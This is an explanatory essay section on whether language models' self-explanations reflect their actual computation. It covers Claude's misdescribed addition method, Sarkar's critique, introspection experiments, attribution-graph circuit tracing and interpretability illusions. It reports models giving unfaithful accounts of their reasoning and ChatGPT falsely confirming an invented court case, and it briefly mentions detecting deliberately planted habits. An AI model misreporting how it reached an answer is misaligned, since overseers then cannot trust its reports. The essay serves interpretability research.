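A model's stated reasons can predict every answer it gives and still be wrong about how it reached them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation predicts the answer to every sum the model gets right, so a test that compares only answers would not show that the explanation is wrong. Rudin raised a similar objection to surrogates.

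Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that language models' explanations of their own answers have no connection to the process they describe. LIME and SHAP derive their explanations from the model's behaviour, whereas a self-explanation comes from running the same text generator again. If the model has no access to the activity that produced its first answer, the explanation cannot reflect that activity. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", and thinks it useful for prompting critical thought but not for understanding the model. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had checked a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

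Chater and Myers would still value such reasons as commitments, just as they value the reasons people invent, but that does not make the reasons true.

A more direct reply is to dispute Sarkar's premise. Within one conversation, a language model's later text can draw on intermediate results from its earlier text, so some of the relevant information may be available. Experiments can test whether the model uses it. Pres and colleagues trained a model to generate flips of named coins with different biases. For some coins, the training included flips but not the bias. After consistency training, the model's stated biases tracked its own flips fairly well, even for ten coins left out of that training (R² = 0.64, where 1 is perfect).

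Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a small model on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging that behaviour from changing. The behaviour drifted slightly anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model gave one of the two, its explanation matched the new behaviour 63 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the task. The researchers then copied the model's internal activity from one prompt to another. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both tasks begin by reading the same question, and it was 0.53 in a model trained without the restraint on its behaviour. The difference suggests that training had linked the explanations to the computation behind the answers.

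It is less clear that a model knows more about itself than an outsider could learn. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The simulatability gain from the original explanations was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same evidence about one of them, and the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Hong and Roth found that Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18, so most of the improvement came from information about the passage.

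Sarkar is therefore probably wrong that self-explanations cannot reflect a model's computation, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that a particular one does. This problem is separate from the conflict between coherence and faithfulness, because a lender could remove every contradiction from its model's explanations and still not know whether they describe how the model works.

### Tracing the computation behind one answer

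Explanations based on a model's internals don't rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, also published in March 2025, describes a method that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's steps from one prompt to one output.

The first step is to make the model's parts readable. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement for the model's blocks of neurons, with far more units, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these units respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. (The field calls them "features", but they are not input features like debt or income.)

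Next, the researchers run the model on the prompt and hold fixed its attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words. They also add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that the final output is exactly the same. With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one unit on a later one is a simple product:

effect = activity of the earlier unit × weight of the connection

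The graph shows these effects as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the units, to the output. The researchers then delete the least important arrows, group similar units by hand, and test the result by changing the units' activity in the original model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from "Dallas" to units for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the output became "Sacramento".

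An attribution graph has the same strengths and weaknesses as other local explanations. It can be detailed because it covers one prompt, but its fixed attention pattern and corrections are valid only for that prompt. Because nobody has interpreted the corrections, the match they produce with the original model overstates how much the graph explains. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small research model chose the same next piece of text as the original only about half the time. The Anthropic team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

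A circuit that holds across prompts would be a global or regional explanation. One way to look for such a circuit is to read the connection weights directly, because they are the same for every prompt. But *Circuit Tracing* describes interference as a serious obstacle. Millions of units share the same channels, so two units can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. The researchers reduced this problem by giving more weight to units that are active at the same time. The result then depends on the texts used to measure that activity, so the analyst again has to choose which inputs count. The approach revealed some readable structure in how the model does addition, such as units for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but *Circuit Tracing* leaves the problem of understanding circuits across prompts largely open.

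Later work has made progress on narrower targets. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to show why attention moves where it does, which the original method did not explain. In October 2025 *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* described how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and compares it with the line's usual length. That account holds across many passages but covers only one skill, and a complete account of the model would need a great many like it.

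Explaining a language model involves the same conflict the lender faces. Poyiadzi and colleagues' analysis of faithfulness, complexity and coverage applies directly. A graph for one prompt is fairly faithful but covers almost nothing, and covering more prompts requires either a much larger graph or more errors.

### Labels that fail on other data

A label such as "this neuron responds to legal language" is a small global explanation, because it describes what one component does on every input. Analysts often choose labels by reading the texts that activate the component most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this method can mislead. They examined the same neurons in BERT, an early language model, using several collections of text. A neuron's strongest examples often had an obvious theme in one collection but a different theme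 or none in another. They traced the illusion partly to how the model arranges sentences internally, and partly to each collection containing only a narrow slice of possible English.

This is close to the lender's problem. Each label fits its own data, but the labels contradict one another, and any single short label is wrong for some texts. An analyst can state which texts a label covers, as a regional explanation would, or look for a more complicated description that fits all the texts.

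Friedman and colleagues found a different problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small language models on tasks such as matching brackets and completing computer code. They simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only the few dimensions that varied most, and checked whether the simplified version gave the same outputs. It matched the original well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some tests it failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, while in others it did better than the original, which would have led an analyst who trusted it to overestimate the model.

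This resembles the lender's conflict but is not the same, because the lender knows that a short account has errors and can measure them on its applicants. An analyst in Friedman and colleagues' position sees almost no errors and has no reason to think the simplification has made the explanation less faithful. Adding detail might help, but the analyst cannot tell from the familiar data which detail is missing.

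A similar failure has since appeared in tests of the interpretability tools themselves. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated three tools that read a model's internal activity:

- Sparse autoencoders break the activity into units with short labels.
- Natural-language autoencoders describe the activity in words.
- Activation oracles answer questions about it.

All three tools had helped investigators find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Here, a strong language model had to predict whether editing a prompt would change a naturally occurring behaviour, such as the mistake about randomNum. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than when it read only the conversation. The result was the same for two models being explained and three families of predictor.

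Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted habits are easier to find because they show up as ideas that are not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the model's activity is not surprising. The tools' output generally included both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases.

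In the test, the tools could only read activity, not change it, and the test covered only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether methods that examine a model's circuits would do better. Their result still shows that a label can correctly identify what is active in a model without indicating what effect it has, a limit that more coverage or consistency would not remove.
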